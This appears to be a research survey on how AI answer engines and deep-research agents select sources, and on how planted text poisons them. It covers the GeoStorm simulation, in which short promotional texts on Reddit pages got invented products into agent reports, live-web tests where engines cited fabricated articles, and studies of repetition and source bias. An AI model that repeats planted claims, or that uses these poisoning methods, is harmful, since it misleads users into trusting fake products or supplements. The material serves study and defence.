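OpenAI has disclosed less. One of its help pages says that ranking in ChatGPT search depends on "a number of factors" and that OpenAI can't guarantee anyone top placement. At the Google trial, OpenAI's witness testified that quality problems with outside search providers had led the company to build its own index. OpenAI aimed to answer 80% of queries from that index. The remaining 20% are harder because they depend on obscure sources that OpenAI may not know exist.

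A Microsoft witness testified that AI products treat search results as fact, so bad results lead directly to bad answers. If so, much of the protection against planted text has to come from the search system.

### What the citations suggest

Outsiders can also infer something about how engines choose pages by comparing their citations with ordinary search results. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues sent 1,000 questions such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones" to four AI systems and to Google Search. The Jaccard overlap between the domains each AI system cited and those in Google's top ten results averaged 4.0% for GPT-4o, 11.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15.2% for Perplexity. On more than half the questions, GPT-4o cited no domain from Google's top ten.

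The Gemini result is the most surprising, because Gemini was using Google Search. It may have sent different queries, received a different ranking from FastSearch, or left out many of the results. The measure also exaggerates the difference. If an engine cites five domains and all five are among the ten domains in Google's results, the overlap is only 50%.

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap for AI Overviews when it compared the 100 domains each system cited most often across 11,000 real Google queries. The Jaccard overlap with Google's ordinary results was 68% for AI Overviews but only 25% for a small GPT model with web search. This doesn't contradict the Gemini result, because lists pooled over thousands of questions usually overlap more than lists for a single question. A site that does well in Google Search has a good chance of appearing somewhere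 in AI Overviews, but its rank for one query is a poor guide to whether Gemini will cite it for that query.

The AI systems also cited newer pages. Chen and colleagues asked 100 questions about consumer electronics and 100 about cars, and calculated each page's age from its published dates. The table shows the median age in days.

| System | Consumer electronics | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62 | 148 |
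| GPT-4o | 80 | 162 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 90 | 217 |
| Google Search | 130 | 493 |

The team could date only 43% to 93% of the pages, depending on the system and topic, and undated pages may well be older. They also couldn't tell whether the search systems favoured new pages or the models added terms such as the current year to their queries. Either would give a newly published page a better chance than it has in Google Search. But engines can still use old pages, as one did with the 11-year-old glue joke.

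On 300 other questions about consumer electronics, the same team found that community and social sites made up 34% of Google's results, but 8% of GPT-4o's citations and 1% of Claude's. Independent media made up 57% of GPT-4o's citations and 65% of Claude's. This suggests that some engines filter out much user-generated content before or during citation, even on shopping questions. However, both models are now old, and Reddit ranks first on Google AI and Grok in Liu and colleagues' newer data.

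An engine sometimes chooses a site before it searches, and ChatGPT began doing this far more often in August 2026. All the candidates then come from that site, so a Reddit post competes only with other Reddit posts, and Reddit's general reputation gives none of them an advantage. The model may choose the site based on its training or because OpenAI has instructed it to, and outsiders can't tell which.

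### Owners and licences

Several Chinese engines cite their owners' sites far more than other engines cite those same sites. Liu and colleagues counted each engine's citations to domains that belong to its parent company or a close affiliate. They then compared the share of citations those domains received with their share on the other engines in the sample.

| Engine | Owner | Share of citations to owner's sites | Multiple of baseline | Implied baseline |
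|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenxin | Baidu | 24.4% | 13.7 | 1.8% |
| Doubao | ByteDance | 25.9% | 13.5 | 1.9% |
| Yuanbao | Tencent | 14.2% | 6.3 | 2.3% |

The questions can't explain differences this large, since every engine answered the same ones. But the differences don't prove that companies deliberately raise their own sites in the rankings. A company can index its own platform completely, while rivals may have to crawl it from outside or may be unable to reach parts of it, and this better access would produce the same pattern. Whatever the cause, the effect can be extreme. All 290 citations in the sample to Baidu's platform Baijiahao came from Wenxin.

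Licences are another commercial tie between engines and sites. Google pays Reddit for access to its posts, and OpenAI reached an agreement with Reddit in May 2024. The foundation behind Wikipedia supplies companies with large volumes of its content through a paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise. According to the antitrust ruling, social media companies such as X, Instagram and TikTok also have agreements to provide data feeds to Google.

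A licence can give an engine faster or more complete access to a site, which may affect what it can retrieve. Little evidence suggests that it also raises the site's rank. The ranking signals the court discussed when deciding what Google must share cover links, visits, page quality and spam, and none records whether Google pays the site. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers* page, any public website can appear in ChatGPT search, so a licence isn't necessary for inclusion there. A licence doesn't guarantee citations either, since Reddit's share of ChatGPT answers collapsed in September 2025, 16 months after its agreement with OpenAI. To detect an effect on ranking, researchers would need to compare a site's position just before and after a deal while the rest of the engine stayed the same.

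### When two sources disagree

The search results a model receives may contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the name of the source affects which version a model accepts. They used 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The researchers used 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities so that the models couldn't already know the facts about them. They changed one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality or an event's budget, to make 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They also invented the sources, which were local newspapers and government agencies in fictional places, social media accounts with random usernames, and people with common American names. Each description was a plain table, so that writing quality wouldn't affect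 which one the models chose.

The model saw both tables and a question about the detail that differed, and it had to choose answer A or B. The researchers recorded the probability that it gave to each. If $C$ is the prompt without sources and $P'$ is the raw probability of an answer, the normalised probability of A is

$$P(A \mid C) = \frac{P'(A \mid C)}{P'(A \mid C) + P'(B \mid C)}.$$

They then added a source to each table, which gives a new prompt $C'$, and calculated the source preference:

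$$SP = P(A \mid C') - P(A \mid C).$$

Suppose a model gives A a raw probability of 0.42 and B 0.28 when neither has a source. The normalised probability of A is 0.42/0.70, or 0.60. The researchers then attribute A to a government agency and B to a social media account, and the raw probabilities become 0.56 and 0.14. The normalised probability of A is now 0.80, so the source preference is 20 percentage points in favour of the agency. Subtracting the original 0.60 removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders, because models often favour an option based on its position.

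All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one without. When both claims had sources, the models overall favoured government sources most, then newspapers, and individuals and social media accounts least. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government sources and newspapers above both individuals and social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

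The preferences persisted when the models could answer that the question couldn't be settled. That would have been the sensible answer, but most models rarely gave it. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as in the main test and significantly stronger. In 38, it was significant in the opposite direction. Asking a model which sources are credible is therefore an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow.

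### Repetition

The ranking of sources changed when the weaker source's claim appeared twice. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media accounts, the two ends of the ranking, and presented the social media claim in three ways. The table shows how much each presentation changed the source preference, averaged over the models.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average change (percentage points) |
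|---|---|
| Two identical tables, from two accounts | 33.90 |
| One table, with both accounts named as sources | 6.17 |
| Two identical tables, from the same account | 30.04 |

The number of times the text appeared mattered much more than the number of accounts behind a claim. Every model switched to the social media claim when it appeared in two tables, even if both tables came from the same account. When the claim appeared in only one table that named two accounts, the models still favoured the government's claim.

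Repetition can affect a model's preference much more than the source does. Gemma-3-4B, one of the smaller models, originally favoured the government over social media by 3.4 points, but repetition changed its preference by 33.2 points. Models could also prefer a repeated claim with no source to a claim that had one. Sources still had some influence, because repetition had an even larger effect when neither claim had a source.

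An instruction to consider credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't fully restore the original order. Additional training worked better, though the researchers tried it on only one model.

Repetition is a reasonable guide to the truth if the sources are independent. Suppose a post is three times as likely to appear if a claim is true as it is if the claim is false. Five independent posts would then multiply the odds that the claim is true by $3^5$, or 243. If one person wrote all five, the odds should only about triple, and a reader who mistakes the posts for independent ones will be far too confident.

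When an answer engine retrieves several posts from one platform, it can't assume they are independent. Five accounts recommending the same product in a thread may belong to five satisfied customers or to one seller. Query fan-out could make this worse, because several searches may return the same thread, and the model could read one comment more than once unless the engine removes duplicates. Counting websites instead of posts wouldn't solve the problem, since sites often copy from one another.

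The experiment's results may not hold for live engines. The repeated tables were exact copies, which an engine could easily detect, while people who post on the same subject normally use different words. The models had to answer without first reasoning through the evidence, and commercial models are now much stronger than those tested. The invented facts were also equally plausible, so the models had no other basis for choosing between them. A claim that contradicts what a model learned in training would probably need more support.

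### Do engines treat Reddit like a government website?

Tingwei Zhang, one of the Cornell University researchers behind the deep-research experiments, said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that LLMs treat a random Reddit comment and a government article "almost the same." This appears to contradict the ranking that Schuster and colleagues found.

The two findings can be reconciled because they mostly concern different situations. Schuster and colleagues forced models to choose between incompatible facts, whereas a planted recommendation usually doesn't contradict other sources. A preference for official sources has no effect unless an official source disagrees. Governments seldom rank restaurants, for example, and a sixth restaurant can easily be added to a list of five good ones without contradicting it.

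When sources disagree, a model's preference between them can be small. A model that favours the government by 3.4 points arguably treats the two sources almost the same. The Cornell experiments also altered user-generated pages, so they are stronger evidence that models accept such text than that models would give government pages no more weight.

Zhang's co-author Hal Triedman suggested another reason: models use similarity to the question as a substitute for accuracy. A short passage that closely matches the question can be especially convincing to them. He added that the systems in effect rely on Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors to judge what to trust. Moderators weren't appointed for this, and they may judge a comment by whether it suits their community rather than whether a machine should repeat it as fact.

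Measurements of live engines suggest that they do distinguish between sources, though in a different order from the one in the laboratory. Huang and colleagues broke answers into individual factual statements, about 15 or 16 per answer. They then used another model to estimate how well each cited page supported each statement, based on the best-matching passage in the page. If page $k$ has average support $p_k$ and the mean for all pages cited in the answer is $\bar{p}$, the page's deviation is

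$$d_k = p_k - \bar{p}.$$

If three pages score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, their mean is 0.4, and the last page is 0.3 below it, a deviation of −30 percentage points. In Google's AI Overviews, the average deviation was −22.1 points for forums and social media and +5.4 for Wikipedia. Google therefore often lists a Reddit thread as a source but takes relatively little from it.

Government pages were also below average, by 3.5 points in AI Overviews and 4.2 in the GPT model with search. A page can score low because it covers only one part of the question or repeats less of what the other pages contain, so these scores don't show that the engines treated government pages as less reliable. The method also favours long pages, because they have more passages that could match. When Huang and colleagues averaged over all the passages in a page instead of taking the best one, most of the disadvantage for short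 pages disappeared. Page length might also explain some of the result for forums, particularly if the program failed to collect all the comments in a thread.

Even a real difference of 22 points would offer limited protection, because a manipulator who wants a product named needs to influence only one of the 15 statements, even if the other 14 come from Wikipedia.

### The wording of a page and what the model already knows

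Research on generative engine optimisation began with the wording of pages. In 2024, Aggarwal and colleagues formalised the problem and found that authoritative language, citations, quotations and statistics could affect whether a source appeared in an answer. The same year, Wan and colleagues studied which page a model's answer agrees with when pages conflict. They found that relevance to the question had a large effect and that features people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone, had little.

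These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measured different things. A statistic or quotation gives the model something easy to reuse, which makes the page more visible in the answer, but it doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to take the page's side in a dispute. Huang and colleagues later found a similar pattern in live engines, whose answers drew more on pages with causal language, such as "because", and words expressing certainty, and less on highly subjective pages. This was a correlation, and pages written in that style may simply contain more facts.

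The early experiments also left out the selection stage. Zhang and colleagues note that this research largely used fixed sets of top search results, so the page being tested had already reached the model. A wording change that works under those conditions may not help a page that the engine never retrieves. But wording can also affect selection. Liu and colleagues cite work by Alaofi and colleagues, who found that pages stuffed with the query's words could mislead language models used to judge relevance.

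What the model learned in training also limits how much a retrieved page can change its answer. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rank products and services from a set of search extracts, then altered the extracts and asked again. They compared well-known names, such as car makers, with little-known ones, such as family law firms in Toronto. The table shows how many places the names moved on average.

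| Change to the extracts or instructions | Well-known names | Little-known names |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled the extracts | 2.30 | 4.15 |
| Shuffled them and told the model to use nothing else | 1.52 | 0.46 |
| Swapped two names throughout the extracts | 2.60 | 4.63 |

Unless the model was told to use only the extracts, it moved well-known names less in its rankings than little-known ones, apparently because it relied more on memory for the well-known names. On average, 16% of the names in the well-known rankings didn't appear in any of the extracts. When the model was told to use only the extracts, the little-known names were more stable and moved by less than half a place.

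The swap was supposed to show whether the model followed the evidence, but the numbers are hard to interpret that way. A model that followed it perfectly would exchange the two names and leave the others where they were. In a list of $n$ names, with the pair chosen at random, the average movement would be

$$\frac{2}{n} \cdot \frac{n+1}{3},$$

which is about 0.7 places for a list of ten. The observed movements were several times larger and only slightly greater than those from shuffling alone. They mainly show that the rankings were unstable when the model could also draw on memory, especially for little-known names, where merely reordering the same evidence moved a name by about four places. A new restaurant or an obscure supplement is in that position, and so is a product that someone has invented for a test.

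## What happens when one popular page is altered

Zhang and colleagues made up a dating app, a cryptocurrency, a roadside assistance company and several other products and services, then tested whether deep-research agents would name them in reports. The agents read real search results, but the researchers had added a promotional text, usually about 13 words long, to one user-generated page on each topic. The made-up names appeared in 22% to 37% of reports, depending on the agent.

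### How the simulation works

The researchers wrote a program called GeoStorm that sits between an agent and its search provider. When the agent searches Google through a service called Serper, GeoStorm checks the results for the target page. If the page is there, GeoStorm adds the promotional text to the end of it before the agent sees it. If not, it leaves the results unchanged. The agent therefore reads what it would have read if someone had edited the page and Google had indexed the edit, but the real page stays the same and the public never sees the false claim.

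The study used three open-source agents. STORM researches a subject from three perspectives, Co-STORM has several AI agents discuss it, and OmniThink builds a tree of subtopics. All three ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024.

The researchers began with 230 questions on 199 topics. They chose topics where searches were likely to return user-generated content and where a false answer could do harm, so the questions don't represent web searches in general. A newer model rephrased each question in ten ways, and the researchers filled in different cities and products, which gave 4,334 questions. They drew 176 of these, in 11 clusters of related questions. The largest cluster had 33 questions about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity internet service or reaching its customer service. Others covered brunch in Detroit, antivirus software and dating apps for divorced men over 50.

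The imagined attacker can write on the target page and run ordinary searches, but doesn't know which model the agent uses or exactly what the user will ask. The researchers had two advantages over this attacker. They chose each target from records of what the same agent had retrieved for the same questions, and the model that wrote the promotional texts saw 80% of the questions in each cluster. But they put the text at the end of the page, where an agent that shortens long pages is most likely to cut it.

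### Pages that keep coming up

An edit to one page can affect a whole topic only if agents retrieve that page for many different questions. Let $Q$ be a cluster of related questions and $R(q)$ the set of pages an agent retrieves for question $q$. The recurrence of page $u$ is

$$r(u, Q) = \frac{|\{q \in Q : u \in R(q)\}|}{|Q|}.$$

OmniThink, for example, retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions about whether a Roomba i3 or a Dyson V15 is the better vacuum cleaner, so the video's recurrence was 11/11, or 1. A page retrieved for three of the questions would have a recurrence of 3/11, or 0.27.

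Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if it comes up for at least two questions in a cluster. By this standard, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a recurring user-generated page for every agent. The standard is low, since two questions out of 33 is a recurrence of only 0.06. The number of recurring pages is more informative. STORM had 163, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40, partly because STORM retrieves about 28 pages per question, compared with 12.5 for Co-STORM and six for OmniThink.

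The number of recurring pages also varied by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages for the Comcast questions but only one for questions about weight-loss supplements, and the other two agents found none for those. The researchers suggest that health authorities and similar sites dominate the results on weight loss. Across all topics, user-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit.

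The three agents use the same search provider, but their recurring pages overlapped little. The Jaccard overlap was about 0.20 between Co-STORM and each of the others, and 0.125 between STORM and OmniThink. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 pages, so editing one of those could affect both agents. But an attacker who studied only one agent could easily choose a page that another never retrieves.

### From the page to the report

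By the formula from the first section, the overall mention rate $\Pr[M]$ is the exposure rate $\Pr[E]$ times the mention rate after exposure, $\Pr[M \mid E]$. For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506, or about 0.307. The table shows the results for all three agents, as percentages, with one altered page per topic and with three.

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page: exposure | 60.6 | 76.2 | 57.4 |
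| One page: mention given exposure | 50.6 | 48.6 | 37.8 |
| One page: mention in all reports | 30.7 | 37.1 | 21.7 |
| Three pages: exposure | 66.1 | 87.5 | 78.7 |
| Three pages: mention given exposure | 61.9 | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Three pages: mention in all reports | 40.9 | 45.8 | 32.8 |

The study's headline result, 38% to 51%, is in the second row and counts only exposed runs, those in which the search returned the altered page. *Security of Deep Research Agents*, a survey by Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives the same range as the share of reports that cite the page, but citing the page is different from mentioning the invented name, and the rates differ. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every exposed run but mentioned the invented name in only half of them.

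Small differences between the agents mean little. Even if all 176 questions count, Co-STORM was exposed to the altered page about 107 times, so the 50.6% rate at which it repeated the name after exposure has a sampling error of about plus or minus nine points. The true uncertainty is larger because questions in the same cluster share one planted text. STORM had a higher overall rate than Co-STORM because its searches returned the altered page more often. Once exposed, the two agents were about equally likely to repeat the name.

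Adding the text to every page retrieved from a community, such as a subreddit, raised STORM's overall mention rate to 51.4%. OmniThink's exposure rose to 86.4%, but its overall mention rate was 20.0%, slightly lower than when one page was altered. The wider attack may have put the text on pages less relevant to the question, which OmniThink then used less.

The formula assumes that the text is still online when the search engine indexes the page. Zhang and colleagues didn't test how long such text survives moderation or how long the page stays high in the results. If $S$ is the event that the text survives long enough,

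$$\Pr[M] = \Pr[S] \cdot \Pr[E \mid S] \cdot \Pr[M \mid E].$$

If moderators removed half of these additions before Google indexed them, STORM's overall rate of 37.1% would fall to about 18.6%. The rate could be close to zero on a strictly moderated subreddit but might hardly fall on an abandoned forum.

### Extracts, full threads and text length

Reddit blocks the simple page requests these agents make, so in the main test they saw only the extract shown in search results. An extract has about 25 words, so adding 13 makes the planted text about a third of what the agent reads from that page. This favours the attacker much more than a long thread of other people's comments would.

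The researchers tested full threads from a Reddit archive, which had a median length of about 1,000 words. They added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. After exposure, Co-STORM mentioned the invented name in 52.5% of runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

The full-thread rates were 9 to 12 points lower than those in the three-page test, which is the fairer comparison. Zhang and colleagues call the decline modest, but they compare full threads with the one-page test on extracts. The planted text was also ten times longer in the full-thread test. Exposure also fell, leaving overall mention rates of 18.8% for Co-STORM, 30.7% for STORM and 18.3% for OmniThink. Full threads therefore weaken the attack considerably but don't stop it.

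How an agent selects passages also matters. In each turn of the discussion, Co-STORM joins the text from its search results and keeps the first 1,000 words, and short extracts usually fit within that limit. STORM does much the same with a limit of 4,000 words. OmniThink splits pages into chunks of about 1,000 characters and keeps the three closest in meaning to each section of the report. This filter is probably why OmniThink was the most resistant of the three, but it selects for relevance, so it offers little protection against a relevant false claim.

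For the Comcast questions, the researchers compared texts of seven lengths. With about eight words, Co-STORM named the invented service in 15% of exposed runs and STORM in 43%. With about 21 words, Co-STORM's rate was 100% and STORM's was 89%, and longer texts did no better. OmniThink's rate stayed between 25% and 50% at every length. Its rates are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that each may come from only eight exposed runs.

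The results for length are noisy. At about 13 words, Co-STORM's rate for the same cluster was 72% in this test but 41% in the main test. The wording may have differed slightly, or the agent may have run different searches. Because the two results differ by 31 points, the data aren't precise enough to determine exactly how many words an attacker needs.

### Which topics resist

Mention rates varied more between topics than between agents. For eight of the clusters in the one-page test, the table shows the percentage of exposed runs in which the report named the invented product or service.

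| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 66.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 72.7 | 81.8 | 40.0 |
| Brunch in Detroit | 88.9 | 70.0 | 30.0 |
| Mexican food near Austin | 62.5 | 27.3 | 50.0 |
| Cancelling Comcast Xfinity | 41.2 | 43.5 | 61.5 |
| Cancelling Amazon Prime | 28.6 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Cryptocurrency to buy | 30.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
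| Roomba or Dyson | 14.3 | 18.2 | No exposure |

Several of these clusters have only 11 questions, so one or two reports can change a percentage a lot. Still, the contrast between roadside assistance and cryptocurrency is large. The researchers conjecture that a new roadside company fits naturally into a list of alternatives, while the model is less likely to accept claims about an unknown coin. Its training data also probably covered Bitcoin and Ethereum well, and models tend to keep well-known names in their answers, as described in the last section. The vacuum cleaner question may be harder to manipulate simply because the user has asked about two particular products, which leaves little room for a third.

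The empty cell is odd because OmniThink had retrieved the same video for all of these questions in the unaltered runs, but it never received the planted text. The search results may have changed, or the program may have failed to recognise the page. If the results changed, even a page that was once retrieved for every question can be an unreliable target.

The attack also failed on the two clusters about supplements, because the altered pages rarely appeared in the results. The researchers returned to supplements after forum moderators reported real campaigns of this kind. This time they collected posts from supplement communities on Reddit, kept those asking whether to take a substance with little reliable evidence behind it, and had a model rewrite them as 460 questions for Co-STORM. The planted text promoted a compound that doesn't exist.

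The text reached the agent in 99 runs (21.5%), and 46 of those runs produced a report that named the compound. This was 46.5% of exposed runs and 10% of all reports. The rate after exposure is close to Co-STORM's 50.6% in the main test, so the overall rate fell mostly because the agent encountered the text less often. These questions covered many different substances, so a single page was less likely to come up for all of them.

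The 10% figure may still overestimate the rate for ordinary users. The questions came from Reddit posts, so a search could return the post a question was based on, and someone who had never used Reddit might phrase the question differently. But the result matters even if the true rate is much lower, because a false recommendation could lead someone to buy a supplement that harms them.

### Gemini and OpenAI cite very different amounts

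Zhang and colleagues put the 176 questions to OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research and counted the citations. They didn't attack any commercial product, because they couldn't intercept what the companies' servers retrieve and considered it unethical to publish false claims on the live web.

User-generated content made up 12.1% of Gemini's citations (623 of 5,157) but only 0.4% of OpenAI's (3 of 748). A typical Gemini report had three or four links to user-generated pages, while OpenAI's product gave about one per 59 reports. Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video about cancelling Xfinity that it cited in 19 reports, or 58% of those in the Comcast cluster.

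Both products answered the same questions, so the topics can't account for the difference. Heavy reliance on user-generated content is a design choice, since a company can build a deep-research product that rarely cites it, even on subjects that people discuss mostly in forums. But OpenAI's low figure doesn't prove that its product is safe, because the product may read forum posts without citing them. The counts also don't show whether the difference arises in the search, the selection of passages or the rules for citations.

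Press coverage of an earlier draft made the problem sound larger and more certain. 404 Media reported that nearly a quarter of all citations came from user-generated sites and described the agents as the kind that power ChatGPT and Google's AI search. In the current version, those sites account for 17% to 19% of citations for the three open-source agents and a lower share for the two commercial products. The figure closest to a quarter is 23.4%, the share of pages OmniThink retrieved, rather than cited, from those sites.

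### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini is now far behind the best models. Nobody appears to have repeated the Cornell experiment on a newer model, but several teams have run related tests.

The nearest comparison for what happens after exposure is *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study mixed 770 pages promoting invented brands into a collection of 72,039 real pages and let ten agents search it. When the false claims appeared as plain assertions, typically in personal or community posts, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed an invented brand in 29.7% of exposed runs and GPT-5.6 in 33.3%. When the pages included apparent supporting evidence, such as ratings and certifications, the rates were 51.6% and 46.8%.

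These rates aren't much lower than GPT-4o-mini's, even though endorsement is a stricter test than mention. The problem clearly persists in more capable models. But the agents could find many planted pages, so the experiment doesn't show what one altered page would do.

In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) saved ten search results for each of 225 products, replaced a real brand with an invented one in some of the results, and asked models for recommendations. In one test, they altered only a single page. This test used six open-weight models and covered phones, home appliances and electronic accessories. The models recommended the invented brand in 2% to 27% of cases when the altered page was in first place, and in 1% to 4% when it was in any lower position.

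Electronics may be a hard category to manipulate, because models have learned about the leading brands in training. When Luo and Chen altered the top three pages and tested 12 models, the average rate was 23% for phones and computers, 60% for supplements and 82% for restaurants. This fits the Cornell results, in which invented places to eat did better than an invented cryptocurrency. Adding a promotional paragraph was usually less effective than replacing the real brand, apparently because the remaining mentions of real brands steered the models back towards those brands. But adding text is the more realistic attack, because a Reddit commenter can't rewrite what others have said.

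The results for particular models depend heavily on the test. With three altered pages, Luo and Chen found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 13.3%. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) used three false pages that agreed with one another and appeared to come from independent sources. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never made the attacker's recommendation, while Gemini 3 Flash made it in 72.7% of cases.

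Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Luo and Chen used mostly Chinese shopping questions and gave the models a fixed set of genuine pages in which only the brand had changed. The other team used English questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, wrote the false pages from scratch, and let the models search again. Claude often suspected that the false pages were coordinated and used the remaining pages to answer. It would have had less chance to detect manipulation in an ordinary-looking page with only one name changed. A model that passes one of these tests may still fail on a different kind of planted text.

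The second team also found that changing only the search extract had an average success rate of just 1.2%. Such changes were often enough in the Cornell test, but the agents there had nothing to check the extract against, because Reddit had blocked them from reading the page. In the second team's test, the models usually also received the text of the page, which didn't support the altered extract. An agent with full access to Reddit might therefore be harder to influence through extracts, though it would also read comments that never appear in them.

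Deep-research agents can also adopt false factual claims. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) added misleading documents to the search results of two open-source systems running newer models. With one document, the systems adopted its false conclusion in 54.7% of reports on average. In a separate test with three documents, they did so in 61.0% of reports when the documents were written like academic papers and 37.5% when they were written like forum posts. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 85.5% of cases when a document arrived just before they wrote the report, compared with 40.5% when it was present from the start, perhaps because later research could displace the earlier claim.

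The same team tested Gemini Deep Research by supplying three documents as files, with its web search still on. The false conclusion appeared in 28% of reports when the documents were written like social posts and in 8% when they came from low-authority sources. An anonymous Reddit comment is both a social post and a low-authority source, so it might succeed even less often. The agent may also give more weight to files a user supplies than to pages it finds itself.

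Promotional text can get a product mentioned without making it the agent's first choice. In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues found that such text almost never made a product the report's top pick, but text that introduced an invented standard for comparing products did so in 16% to 28% of reports. They also reviewed 34 studies published up to September 2026 and found none that tested a complete poisoning attack on a commercial product.

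## What happens when test articles are published on the live web

The simulations began with the altered page already in the search results. In spring 2026, Liu and colleagues instead published articles on the live web and asked ten commercial answer engines about them. Within a week, eight of the ten had cited an article about a concept the team had invented. Articles on a question that people already discuss did much worse.

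### Twenty-seven articles on nine platforms

For each engine, the team chose the highest-ranked site in that engine's citation map where it could publish. Some engines had the same site, so this gave nine platforms. Seven were Chinese (Baijiahao, WeChat, CSDN, SMZDM, Zhihu, Sohu and Douyin), and two were YouTube and Medium. In April the team published three articles on each platform, one each about an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented ergonomic keyboard.

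Each article contained markers, which are made-up names and figures that researchers can recognise if they appear in an answer. The team first checked that the engines knew nothing about the invented topics. If $S_i(t)$ is 1 when engine $i$ already gives a substantive answer about topic $t$, and 0 otherwise, the prior knowledge density is

$$PKD(t) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} S_i(t).$$

The team required a score below 0.05. With ten engines, the score moves in steps of 0.1, so a topic could pass only if none of the engines returned any information about it. For the question about programmers, which has plenty of real coverage, the team applied the same test to the markers.

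The team then asked each engine five questions a day on each topic for a week and collected 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a test article and 75 (7.5%) repeated a marker.

The paper also gives much higher rates: 62.9% of answers about the invented concept cited a test article and 32.2% repeated a marker. These count only the answers from the day an engine first cited an article on that topic. All 176 citing answers stay in the calculation, but the total for the three topics falls from 1,004 to 375:

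$$\frac{176}{1004} = \frac{375}{1004} \cdot \frac{176}{375} \approx 0.374 \cdot 0.469.$$

Like the after-exposure rates in the Cornell simulation, the higher rates exclude engines that never found an article. Over the full week, about 37% of answers on the invented concept cited a test article, assuming the team got nearly all of the 350 answers it asked for.

The table shows the number of answers about the invented concept from each engine's first citation onward. DeepSeek and Qwen never cited it.

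| Engine | Answers | Cited a test article | Repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | 35 | 30 | 23 |
| Grok | 32 | 30 | 17 |
| Wenxin | 25 | 16 | 12 |
| Kimi | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| Google AI | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 20 | 7 | 2 |
| Perplexity | 35 | 13 | 0 |
| Yuanbao | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Yuanbao's perfect citation rate comes from only five answers, so the difference between the last two columns is more informative. Google AI, ChatGPT and Perplexity cited test articles 35 times between them but repeated a marker in only four answers. Their users often got a link to a false article in an answer that didn't repeat its distinctive claims.

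The other two topics did worse. Articles about programmers appeared in 16 answers, from Wenxin, Qwen and Perplexity, and three answers repeated a marker. Articles about the keyboard appeared in 31 answers, from Doubao, Wenxin and Qwen, and four repeated a marker. ChatGPT, Google AI and Grok cited no articles on either topic all week. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing discussion dilutes a new article, which fits the results for programmers. The keyboard was as new to the web as the concept, but questions about which keyboard to buy probably brought up pages about real keyboards. The kind of question asked also differed between topics, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

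### Ten more invented topics

The invented concept might have been an unusually easy case, so the team tested ten more topics, including a toy, a theme park, a soymilk shop and a television programme. It published one post per topic on each of the three platforms that had worked best, Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, and collected 210 answers on each topic over seven days.

Nine of the ten topics produced at least one citation or marker in their 210 answers. For those nine, between 22% and 58% of answers cited a test post. Over all 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited one and 28.8% repeated a marker, though DeepSeek again cited nothing. The tenth topic, a scented storage box, produced neither, apparently because the engines misread its name or rewrote it into something else.

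The engines also repeated far more of what they cited. There were 89 answers with a marker for every 100 with a citation, compared with 43 in the first experiment. When somebody asks about a soymilk shop that doesn't exist, an engine that has found three posts about it has few other sources to draw on.

### Where to post and how much

The next experiment compared sites that engines often cite with sites they rarely or never cite. The team wrote five pairs of articles about obscure but real travel destinations and published one article from each pair on each kind of site. The articles in a pair had the same structure and length but gave conflicting details, so the team could tell from an answer which one the engine had used.

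The article on the often-cited platform appeared first in all five pairs. If both articles in a pair were equally likely to come first, this would happen about 3% of the time. The team then kept adding posts on the less-cited platforms. In the best case, a post appeared after the team had published 20 on a platform that engines had cited only three times in the earlier citation map. In the worst case, the team put 40 posts on a WordPress site it hosted itself and got no citation within a week.

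These numbers don't show how many posts on one platform are equivalent to a post on another. The test stopped at the first sign of a post in any answer, so the weak platform with 20 posts matched the strong one only in getting a post into at least one answer. Each pair also used a different destination and a different combination of platforms.

A separate experiment varied the number of articles on Sohu, an often-cited platform. The team invented six topics, published a different number of articles about each, and asked ten engines five questions per topic.

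| Articles | Citations | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 30.5 |
| 5 | 65 | 13.0 |
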